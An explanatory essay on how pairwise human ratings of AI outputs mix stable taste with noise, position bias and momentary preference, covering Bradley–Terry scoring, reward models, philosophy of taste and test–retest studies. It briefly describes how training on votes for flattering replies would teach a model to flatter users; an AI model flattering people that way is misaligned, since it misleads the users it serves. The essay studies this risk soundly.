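# Separating stable taste from momentary preference in human ratings of AI outputs

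## What one choice between two AI outputs contains

Developers of AI models use human judgment to train models to give answers that people like and to rank finished models against each other. Both usually use pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called the rater, sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The outputs may be essays, pictures, computer programs or reports.

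A rater's choice between two AI outputs on one occasion is a momentary preference, whatever produced it. The people who collect these choices often want to know the rater's stable taste, which is a tendency to favour certain qualities of style, form or manner across occasions and comparable cases. Taste influences the choice, but so do the output's correctness and length, the rater's mood, and the side of the screen on which the output appeared.

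Training on human comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on control problems, then from about 2019 on language models, and the success of ChatGPT made it famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of a longer process, in which developers also train models on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Lambert describes the part that uses human preferences as largely about style and likings that are hard to quantify, so taste matters a good deal to it.

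### Collecting the comparisons

Arena is a public website where anyone can send a request to two unnamed models at once and vote for the better reply. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards its rankings. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to data science. A user uploads a dataset with a question, and two models each write code and produce a full report, which takes them twelve minutes on average. The platform randomly assigns the reports to positions A and B and hides the models' names until the user has voted. Over four months, it gathered 2,038 votes from 779 people.

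Training data also comes from paid raters who follow written instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which the chip maker NVIDIA had three to five people judge each of about 40,000 pairs of responses. Raters chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marked neither response as valid. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers then averaged the three judgments that agreed best. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This is sensible for a developer who wants clean data, but it also removes some of the cases in which tastes differ.

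The rating form also matters, because a five-point scale has a midpoint that lets raters record a tie, while an eight-point scale makes them choose one response. Either way, as Lambert explains, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training, labelling one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only better than the other response, so both may be wrong.

### From choices to scores

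To turn a pile of choices into a ranking, analysts mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every item a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are often easier to work with. A 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, equals s_A − s_B.

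Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two items that were never compared directly can still be scored on the same scale through opponents they share. The leaderboard of Sun and colleagues scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Opus 5 is 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on it, which gives Claude Opus 5 odds of about 2.15 to 1, or a 68% chance, of winning a vote between them.

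The Bradley–Terry model's scores have no zero point, so adding five to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can therefore make identical choices even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. The model also assumes that a single ordering lies behind the choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock-paper-scissors as a case where no set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities. Twelve AI models form 66 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only eleven free numbers to describe them.

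People's choices do not always follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that even then, with enough data, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. They also identify the preference information in the data as the probability, for each request and pair of outputs, that one output beats the other. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not reveal the reasons behind that probability.

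### From scores to training

A leaderboard needs scores for a dozen models. Training needs scores for millions of outputs that nobody has compared, and for this developers build a reward model. They take a language model and add a small final layer, so that it reads a request with a response and returns one number. During training it processes the chosen and the rejected response to the same request, and the developers penalise it by

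−log( σ( r_chosen − r_rejected ) )

where *r* is the number it returned and σ is the logistic function again. If the two responses get equal scores the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 ahead, and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 behind. After many thousands of such pairs the reward model can score responses it has never met. The developers then let the AI system they are training write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

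Anything that regularly influenced the raters can therefore end up in the trained system. According to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, the single number has to reflect helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the Bradley–Terry formula is a local approximation, and that using it doesn't require believing that human values come as single numbers.

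### The parts of a single vote

DSArena gives some idea of how mixed a vote can be. Users could tick one or more reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. They ticked "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%. Sun and colleagues also gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users had picked the more correct report in only 40.5% of those pairs. The sample is small and AI judges decided what counted as correct, but a good share of votes seems to have favored presentation over substance (how correct an output is and how well it does the task).

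One can write the mixture down as a sum. Take the log-odds that a given rater picks A over B on a given day, and let each term be positive when it favours A:

log-odds of picking A = substance + surface features + shared taste + personal taste + passing state + position

This illustrative model combines standard parts, most of which appear in Cattelan's review. *Substance* is the difference in quality between the two outputs, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry part of the model. *Surface features* covers the effect of properties such as length or flattery, which statisticians add to the model as measured properties of the outputs. *Shared taste* is the part of stable taste that raters have in common.

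*Personal taste* is the part of a choice that is specific to one rater, and modelling it requires a term that depends on both the person and the item. Cattelan analyses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. Students with good Italian tended to prefer Milan, and those with good French tended to prefer Paris. A rater characteristic that affects both options equally, as age might, cancels out when the two are compared.

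The *passing state* also affects the choice only if it favours one output. A bad mood that makes both look worse by the same amount has no effect. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone allowed for the impression an item makes to vary from one occasion to the next, so the same judge may reverse a verdict on the same pair. *Position* works like home advantage in sport, and statisticians model it with the same kind of extra term.

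Suppose now that A and B are two explanations of how vaccines work, equally correct and equally long. A is warm and chatty, B is dry. Most raters lean a little towards the warm one. This rater generally prefers dry prose, and rather strongly, but has spent the morning on stiff official documents and is glad of some warmth. A is on the left, and raters on this site slightly favour the left. With invented numbers:

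| Term | After the stiff documents | On an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0 | 0 |
| Surface features | 0 | 0 |
| Shared taste | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Personal taste | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Passing state | +0.7 | 0 |
| Position | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| **Sum** | **+0.4** | **−0.3** |
| **Chance of picking A** | **60%** | **43%** |

The rater's stable taste, shared and personal parts together, comes to −0.5. By taste alone, this person would pick A 38% of the time. That morning, however, A is the more likely choice, and someone who recorded the vote as evidence of a taste for warm prose would get the direction of the rater's stable taste wrong.

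An analyst can't tell from one vote which factors produced it. A second rater with no taste either way could be comparing a different pair, in which A is slightly more correct. Substance is then +0.4, everything else is 0, and the chance of picking A is again 60%. Because a vote for A is equally probable in both cases, it gives the analyst no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Even a hundred votes under unchanged conditions would only help estimate the total of +0.4, not how it divides among the factors. Swapping the sides would help distinguish the two cases. In the first, position would become −0.2 and the total would fall to 0, so the chance of picking A would be 50%. In the second, the total would stay at +0.4 and the chance at 60%.

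Some randomness remains even when all six terms are fixed, because the model still gives a 60% chance, not 100%. This randomness and the passing state together make up rater noise, the variation in one rater's choices that does not recur when the same comparison is repeated.

The sum simplifies in at least two ways. It treats the terms as independent, although a tired rater may well rely more on length than a fresh one. It also separates surface features from shared taste, although the border between them is partly a matter of convention. If nearly everybody likes a tidy table, an analyst could put that liking under either heading, depending on whether they think it deserves to count.

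### Confounds and odds ratios

A confound is a feature that moves choices and can be mistaken for taste. Common examples are length, flattery and screen position. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, presented in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whichever response they read last. The percentages fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the difference came from substance or position. DSArena avoids this ambiguity by assigning sides at random, so that over many votes neither side gets the better reports.

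Analysts measure how strongly a feature is associated with winning by its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of winning change when the feature increases by one unit. In DSArena, the odds ratio for the number of figures in a report was 1.68 per standard deviation, which is a typical-sized gap between two reports. If A and B would otherwise have even odds, a gap of that size in A's favour raises A's odds to 1.68 to 1, a 63% chance of winning. If A already had a 90% chance, the same gap would raise it only to about 94%, because the ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. In the additive model, an odds ratio of 1.68 corresponds to a term of +0.52, its natural logarithm.

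Sun and colleagues obtained the 1.68 while controlling for which models had written the reports and for eight other measured features, including the number of words and tables. They had no measure of correctness, so if reports with more figures also tended to contain better analysis, some of the 1.68 reflects that analysis rather than the figures themselves.

To isolate taste, researchers have to hold some terms of the sum fixed while another varies. Showing the same pair to the same person a week later keeps the outputs fixed while the passing state changes, though over a long enough gap taste may change too. Asking again after the person has spent time with the output lets the first impression fade. If many people judge the same pair, the personal term varies around the shared one. A person's recurring preferences become easier to see once they have judged many pairs. Researchers can also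 write the pairs themselves, giving both outputs the same content so that the substance term is close to zero. On a public site they can't control the outputs this way, so they must estimate the effect of surface features from the votes. Another option is to choose and prepare the raters, which changes whose taste enters the sum and perhaps how much the passing state affects the ratings.

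## What distinguishes taste from a preference of the moment

In the sum above, taste is whatever a rater keeps liking. In ordinary English, the word usually implies praise as well, so someone who has liked the same ugly wallpaper for forty years wouldn't normally be called a person of taste. The word therefore covers both stability, which is whether the liking recurs, and discernment, which is the ability to recognise good work by some standard.

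A liking can recur without being discerning, and a choice can be sound without ever recurring. With AI outputs, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Good by the standard | Poor by the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **The liking recurs** | An editor compares summaries for months and keeps picking those that put the main finding first. | A user keeps picking replies that open by praising the question, including replies that get the answer wrong. |
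| **The liking does not recur** | A rater who normally goes for the longer reply has a sick relative, reads two replies about a drug interaction closely, and picks the short one, which is right. | At the end of a shift, a rater picks a clumsy poem about a lighthouse because of a holiday photo on the desk. |

If the editor and the flattered user saw the same pairs again a month later, both would mostly repeat their choices, so the repeat test would not tell them apart. A researcher would need a standard from outside their choices, such as a fact-check or a panel of other editors. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters would keep the flattered user and might well lose the rater with the sick relative.

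Discernment depends on whether the qualities that affect the total, whichever term they fall under, are ones that the standard counts in an output's favour. It is not another term to add to the sum, and it is separate from stability, which concerns which terms recur when the comparison is repeated.

### Good taste and who decides it

Philosophers have mostly written about taste as discernment. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argues that people treat all tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in merit. He grants that it has become common sense to say that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel different things about one poem and all be right. But anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

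Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show that one person can judge better than another. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. Then someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Judgments of some AI outputs can be checked in a similar way. A programmer who dislikes the feel of a piece of code may turn out to have sensed a bug. But no such discovery could settle a disagreement about a letter of condolence.

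For cases like the letter, Hume relies on the joint verdict of good critics, which he calls "the true standard of taste and beauty". A good critic has strong sense and delicate feeling, has practised, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. Hume recognises that we need a way to identify such critics without already knowing what is good, and answers that whether somebody has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue over like any other. We can find out how much poetry a person has read, or whether they stand to gain from the verdict, but delicacy is hard to establish without more tests like the key in the barrel.

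Hume also connects discernment with time. A first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides a work's real merits, and florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. So he would distrust a vote cast seconds after two poems appeared on a screen. But one person's lasting preference doesn't prove that something is good. Hume's example is Homer, whose appeal lasted two thousand years and survived several changes of religion. That is much stronger evidence of merit than one user's lasting fondness for compliments.

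Hume calls some preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. One reader, for example, likes concision and another a rich, copious style. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Such preferences are very close to the personal taste in the sum. The second example also shows that taste can drift over the decades without any loss of discernment.

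The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu casts doubt on the critics themselves. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) summarises his book *Distinction* as arguing that social class determines our tastes, and that cultivating them largely means learning the styles and codes of the elite in order to rise. The blogger dynomight says more bluntly, in *Taste games*, that we like things when it benefits us to like them. Tastes of this kind can be extremely stable, since a person's upbringing doesn't change, but their stability is no reason to think that the approved things are better. If ten professional designers prefer the same poster, they may all have seen the same merit or all learned the same code at similar schools, and their votes would look the same in either case.

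Nguyen finds Bourdieu's account "oppressively jaded" because it hides the personal side of taste. For example, she always orders cardamom pastries in cafés, a habit she picked up from a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. Other people clearly shaped that taste, but competition for status seems a poor explanation of it. She prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which someone who calls a thing beautiful cannot prove it and can only try to persuade others to agree. On this view, people refine their tastes by explaining them to each other. A click on "A is better" doesn't record any such explanation, though some datasets, including NVIDIA's, ask raters for a sentence or two of justification.

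Nguyen mainly criticizes the technology industry, whose leaders now say taste will still matter when AI can make anything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called it "a new core skill". Nguyen complains that people who invoke taste in this way often fail to explain what it is. They still treat it as measurable, or at least as something to rank people by, like pay, so that having good taste means having more of it than others. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* makes a related criticism. For Kant, to call something beautiful is to claim that everyone ought to agree. The industry still implies that everyone ought to agree, but bases that claim on one executive's private choice.

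Both criticisms concern discernment without a stated standard, and on that point they seem right. They apply to anyone who recruits raters for their good taste without stating the standard for it, but not to measuring what a rater repeatedly likes, which requires no ranking of people. Standards also change. Nguyen observes that a backlash usually follows once a style becomes dominant, so an editor who always likes the same things could go from discerning to dated within a few years.

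### Preferences about one's own preferences

A standard can also come from the rater. In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his example of two addicts who each want both to take the drug and not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference between the two desires.

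Two users who keep choosing flattering replies can differ in how they regard that preference. One enjoys the compliments and has never thought about them. The other is annoyed at falling for them every time and would gladly turn them off, so her taste is stable but bad by her own standard. Pairwise comparisons would record identical votes from both users, and a model trained on those votes would learn to flatter both.

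The economist Albert Hirschman brought preferences about preferences into economics in *Against Parsimony* (1984). Lambert cites the paper to support the conclusion that preferences may be unmeasurable, which seems too strong, since a researcher could ask people which of their habitual choices they would rather stop making. But their answers would themselves be responses to a question, and some people would describe the preferences they'd like to be seen to have.

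Another approach is to watch what people choose once they can appreciate both options. The Common Reader applies this idea, taken from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, to poetry, food and web pages. In its food example, someone who has enjoyed Indian food cannot think McDonald's is better. This is close to Hume's demand that critics compare many works. But many people who know and love Indian food still sometimes want McDonald's, so a choice made by someone who knows both options may still be a momentary preference.

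### Fixed tastes

Economists have often assumed that tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They say that this thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it as a useful assumption. When behaviour changes, an economist who assumes constant tastes keeps looking for a hidden change in prices or incomes, instead of attributing the change to taste and stopping there.

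Music is their test case, because there tastes do seem to change. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write a person's satisfaction as

U(M, Z)

where M is the amount of music appreciation the person enjoys, Z is everything else, and the function U never changes. People produce M themselves, from the time they spend listening and their skill at it, and each experience of music adds to the skill. Suppose a novice needs two hours to get as much out of a string quartet as a practised listener gets in one. Appreciation then costs the practised listener half as much time, and so that person consumes more of it. Behaviour has changed while the taste, meaning the function U, has stayed the same.

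The same reasoning applies to a rater who enjoys a chatbot's ornate essays at first and cannot bear them after the fiftieth. She may always have liked fresh prose and only later learned to spot the stock phrases. On that description, her taste stayed the same and her discernment improved. Someone else could say that her taste changed, and her votes would fit either description. So even if tastes are fixed in Stigler and Becker's sense, a rater's verdicts can reverse, and a researcher can't count on ratings to repeat.

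Their thesis is also stronger than the study of ratings requires. They hold that tastes don't differ importantly between people, so most of what looks like personal taste would be a difference in skill or circumstances. A developer can use the recurring pattern in a person's choices to predict what they will choose next month without settling whether that thesis is right.

### Preferences made on the spot

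Psychologists have supplied much of the evidence that people's preferences can be unsettled. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever is salient, instead of recalling one they already hold.

His best-known evidence comes partly from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both bets win 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them, but when naming the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

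The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Slovic argues that people who must answer in money give extra weight to the amounts of money in the bet. In one experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash.

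The equivalent with AI outputs would be a rater who picks reply A over reply B when they appear side by side, but gives B the higher mark when each appears alone. Gambling is very different from judging prose, and the casino figures don't show how often raters would do this. But the reversals are regular, and people who construct their preference the same way each time will give the same answer when asked twice. High repeat agreement on one rating form therefore doesn't show that raters had the preference before they saw the form. To test that, a researcher would also have to change the form.

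Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but a rater who contradicts herself about two poems faces no such penalty.

Constructed preferences also weaken the case for reducing people's choices to a single score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, one function can represent them. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and wording, and may form a cycle when the choices are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

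### Answers with no opinion behind them

A constructed preference at least responds to something in the options, whereas a non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the issue. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one year was a poor guide to their answer in another, and answers four years apart matched almost as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have changed more over four years than over two. Random answers would match equally badly over either interval. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the issue and answered more or less at random.

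*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to the ratings used in RLHF. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. When a rating form forces a choice between two outputs, these people's votes look the same as everyone else's.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by the content being rated. If two greetings differ by a comma, there's hardly anything to prefer, so a rater who strongly favours one today and the other tomorrow is probably showing a non-attitude. But the same person can reasonably find a neutral reply to a contested political question balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday. That is a constructed preference, and it carries some information about what the person cares about. The researchers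 acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that Converse's results don't apply to all ratings because comparing two concrete outputs can be easier than answering an abstract policy question. They expect the problem to be worst where raters judge values or something unfamiliar.

### How writers on AI use the distinction

Some recent writers on AI ratings define taste by its stability, and others by its discernment. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, runs a continuing study called HUMAINE, in which people talk to two unnamed models and compare them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, defines a preference as a choice treated as a data point, and taste as the faculty that produces good choices, the sense that an answer is good and not merely liked.

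Prolific defines taste as discernment, which requires a standard to judge against. Its main standard is whether an answer achieved the user's goal, as scored by an AI model. A vote counts as a "taste win" when the more effective answer wins without relying on length or flattery. This is reasonable to measure, but it is closer to substance than to a person's lasting preference for a certain style. Prolific does find that people have recurring ways of judging, such as letting one aspect of a comparison decide the whole, but it treats these as separate from taste.

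Ghafouri and colleagues use four criteria from survey research to judge whether a response reflects a genuine preference. Suppose a rater prefers dry explanations to warm ones. Her preference is stable over time if she still picks dry explanations next month. It is robust to wording if she makes the same choice when the instructions phrase the question differently. It predicts behaviour if she also sets her own AI assistant to a terse style. It is coherent if it goes together with related preferences, perhaps for plain page layouts over decorated ones.

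Stability over time, robustness to wording and coherence are all ways a preference can recur. Predicting behaviour goes a little further, because it connects ratings to what the person does when nobody asks for one. None of these four criteria involves quality. The flattered user would meet them all by picking the flattering reply next month and under any instructions, using the most flattering assistant at home, and enjoying compliments from shop assistants. That preference is genuine, but it isn't taste by Prolific's definition.

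Consistent raters may also interpret a criterion differently from the developer. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies that reading consistently for months. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks will not reveal this. A researcher has to ask raters how they understand the criteria, or analyse whether different groups use them differently.

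### Whether there is a taste to find

In many cases, people may have no settled taste until somebody asks. Ghafouri and colleagues think the evidence points this way for many subjects, with people working out a judgement on the spot from whatever the question and the outputs suggest to them. If so, a rater who has never thought about the tone of vaccine explanations would have no taste in the matter until two of them appeared on the screen, and the taste they then formed would depend partly on the options and cues shown there.

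This is a serious objection to the view that taste is stored in the head, but a weaker one to the view that taste is a tendency. A loaded die has no stored list of future throws, yet it lands on six too often, and anyone can measure the bias by throwing it repeatedly. Similarly, a rater could construct each choice from scratch and still lean towards dry prose in most of them, because she brings the same habits and sensitivities to each.

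Ghafouri and colleagues consider a version of this reply and largely accept it. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and training on it can be defensible. The 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a total of +1.1 on the scale of the earlier sum. However, Ghafouri and colleagues insist on excluding two cases that can also produce 75%.

A rater may have no preference at all, which is called a non-attitude. Someone who chooses between warm and dry prose by flipping a coin has a 31% chance of choosing dry at least three times in four comparisons, but only a 2% chance of choosing it at least fifteen times in twenty. A longer record therefore helps separate a tendency from chance, though about twenty in a thousand such raters would still appear to prefer dry prose after twenty comparisons.

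The other case is a steady influence unrelated to a liking for dry text. If the dry text was on the left in fifteen of the twenty comparisons, a rater who always clicks left would also choose it 75% of the time. More comparisons would not expose the habit unless the dry text appeared equally often on each side.

Part of the objection still holds, because a rater's tendency depends on the range of occasions it is measured over. If the rater picks dry prose 60% of the time at work and 90% of the time at home, her overall rate is 75% when half the comparisons are done in each place, but 66% when four-fifths are done at work. Neither number is more truly her taste than the other. A study that collects all its ratings at the office, on a single form, measures raters' tendencies at the office when they fill in that form.

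## Repeating the same comparison with the same person

To test how stable a rater's choices are, a researcher can show the rater the same two outputs again. A different answer suggests rater noise or, after a long enough gap, a change of taste. Repeat agreement, which psychologists call test–retest agreement, is the share of comparisons on which a rater makes the same choice the second time.

### Setting up the repeats

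The repeated pairs should be a random sample of those the rater has judged. Close pairs produce more reversals than lopsided ones, so repeating only close pairs would make the rater look more erratic than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a later session where possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. For datasets that many people will use, they suggest repeating 20–30% after one or two weeks.

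They also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. A rater whose true repeat agreement is 75% will usually match 12 to 18 of 20 earlier answers, so the estimate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. With 100 repeats, as in their example, the usual range is about 67% to 83%.

No waiting time is ideal. After a few minutes a rater may remember their earlier answer, and after a year their taste may have changed. Researchers have waited from minutes to months.

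Swapping the sides matters because some raters favour one position. Someone who always clicks left will pick the same output again if the outputs stay in place, and the other output if they switch sides. The researcher counts a match when the rater picks the same output, whichever side it is on. If only half of the repeats are swapped, the gap in agreement between swapped and unswapped pairs shows how much position contributes.

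The rater should not see the earlier choice, and the instructions shouldn't push them towards consistency. In *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018) told students that some pairs would appear twice and that they should feel no pressure to choose the same painting again or a different one.

Scoring is simple when raters only pick A or B. With a graded scale, the researcher has to decide whether a move from "much better" to "slightly better" counts as a change, and with a 100-point scale, how many points do. Chance also produces some agreement, since a rater who flips a coin will match their earlier answers half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

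κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a repeat agreement of 75% means a kappa of 0.5.

### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose a rater picks A over B with probability *p* each time, and the first answer has no influence on the second. The rater picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so

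repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Even a rater with a fairly clear preference, favouring A by four to one, will therefore contradict herself on about a third of the repeats. Agreement rises slowly as preferences get stronger, from 58% for p = 0.7 to 82% for p = 0.9 and about 90% for p = 0.95.

Inferring preferences from the agreement rate is harder, because the rate averages over many pairs. For example, two hypothetical raters, Ana and Ben, could both have a repeat agreement of 75%. Ana has a moderate preference on every pair and picks her favourite about 85% of the time. Ben is certain on half of the pairs and always repeats his choice on them. He chooses at random on the rest, so he repeats those choices half the time.

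The difference matters to anyone trying to predict their votes. A perfect model of Ana would always predict her favourite and be right 85% of the time. A perfect model of Ben would be right on all the pairs he is certain about and half of the others, or 75% overall. In general, if *r* is the repeat agreement, the best possible accuracy lies between *r* and (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2. Work on recommender systems calls the limit that noise in people's ratings sets on prediction the "magic barrier", as in the title of *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017).

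It also matters to a developer deciding what to do next. Asking Ana again about any pair makes her preference clearer, but asking Ben again about the pairs he answers at random wastes money. The developer would do better to find those pairs and record them as ties.

Surprisingly, a third answer doesn't help to tell them apart. The chance that two answers match is 1 − 2p(1 − p), and the chance that three match is 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend on p only through p(1 − p), so raters with the same average on one measure have the same average on the other. Ana and Ben would each give three identical answers on 62.5% of the pairs. A fourth answer, meaning three repeats, does separate them:

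| Four answers to the same pair | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 53% | 56% |
| Three to one | 38% | 25% |
| Two to two | 9% | 19% |

Over a hundred pairs, Ana would split her answers evenly on about 9 and Ben on about 19. With ten answers per pair, the difference is obvious, because Ana would give the same answer all ten times on about 21% of the pairs and Ben on half of them.

### Repeats with chatbot replies

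Few researchers have repeated comparisons of AI outputs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model wrote one reply with personal facts about the user and the other without them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

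They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%), which is the rate that p = 0.8 would give. When they had first called one reply much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%). The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons, one this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The form also allowed the answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may have been preferences that changed to a tie rather than reversed.

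The same researchers trained a reward model that predicted clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which they described as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated such preferences. This treats repeat agreement as the limit on accuracy, which is right only if the participants resembled Ben. If they resembled Ana, a perfect model of each participant could reach about 85%. The figures don't show whether this reward model is close to the limit or could still gain twelve points.

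### Repeats in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in data collected by others. In PRISM, people scored AI replies out of 100 during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. The researchers used software to find very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

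They counted 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, a search of almost 44,000 pairs at the same level of similarity gives an overall rate of 55%.

These rates are a poor measure of repeat agreement, because many of the pairs were not repeats. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. In PluriHarms nobody scored an identical request twice. The 673 observations came from seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other.

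The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On these, 17% of the score differences were larger than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same. This shows sensitivity to wording rather than a change of mind over time.

The nearest thing to a true repeat test is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups:

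| Classification | Cases | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A faulty reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of insurrection leaders, scored 63 and 85 |

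The 57% rate of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 25 non-attitudes would be 28% of all true repeats if there were 88 repeats, but less than 3% if there were 880. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate overall rates this way.

The labels are also interpretations. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk were labeled non-attitudes, but the researchers considered the type of content, among other things, when choosing a label, so the result is partly built into the method. PRISM's scores also come from whole conversations, so a rater may have given the greeting a 10 because of something else in the conversation.

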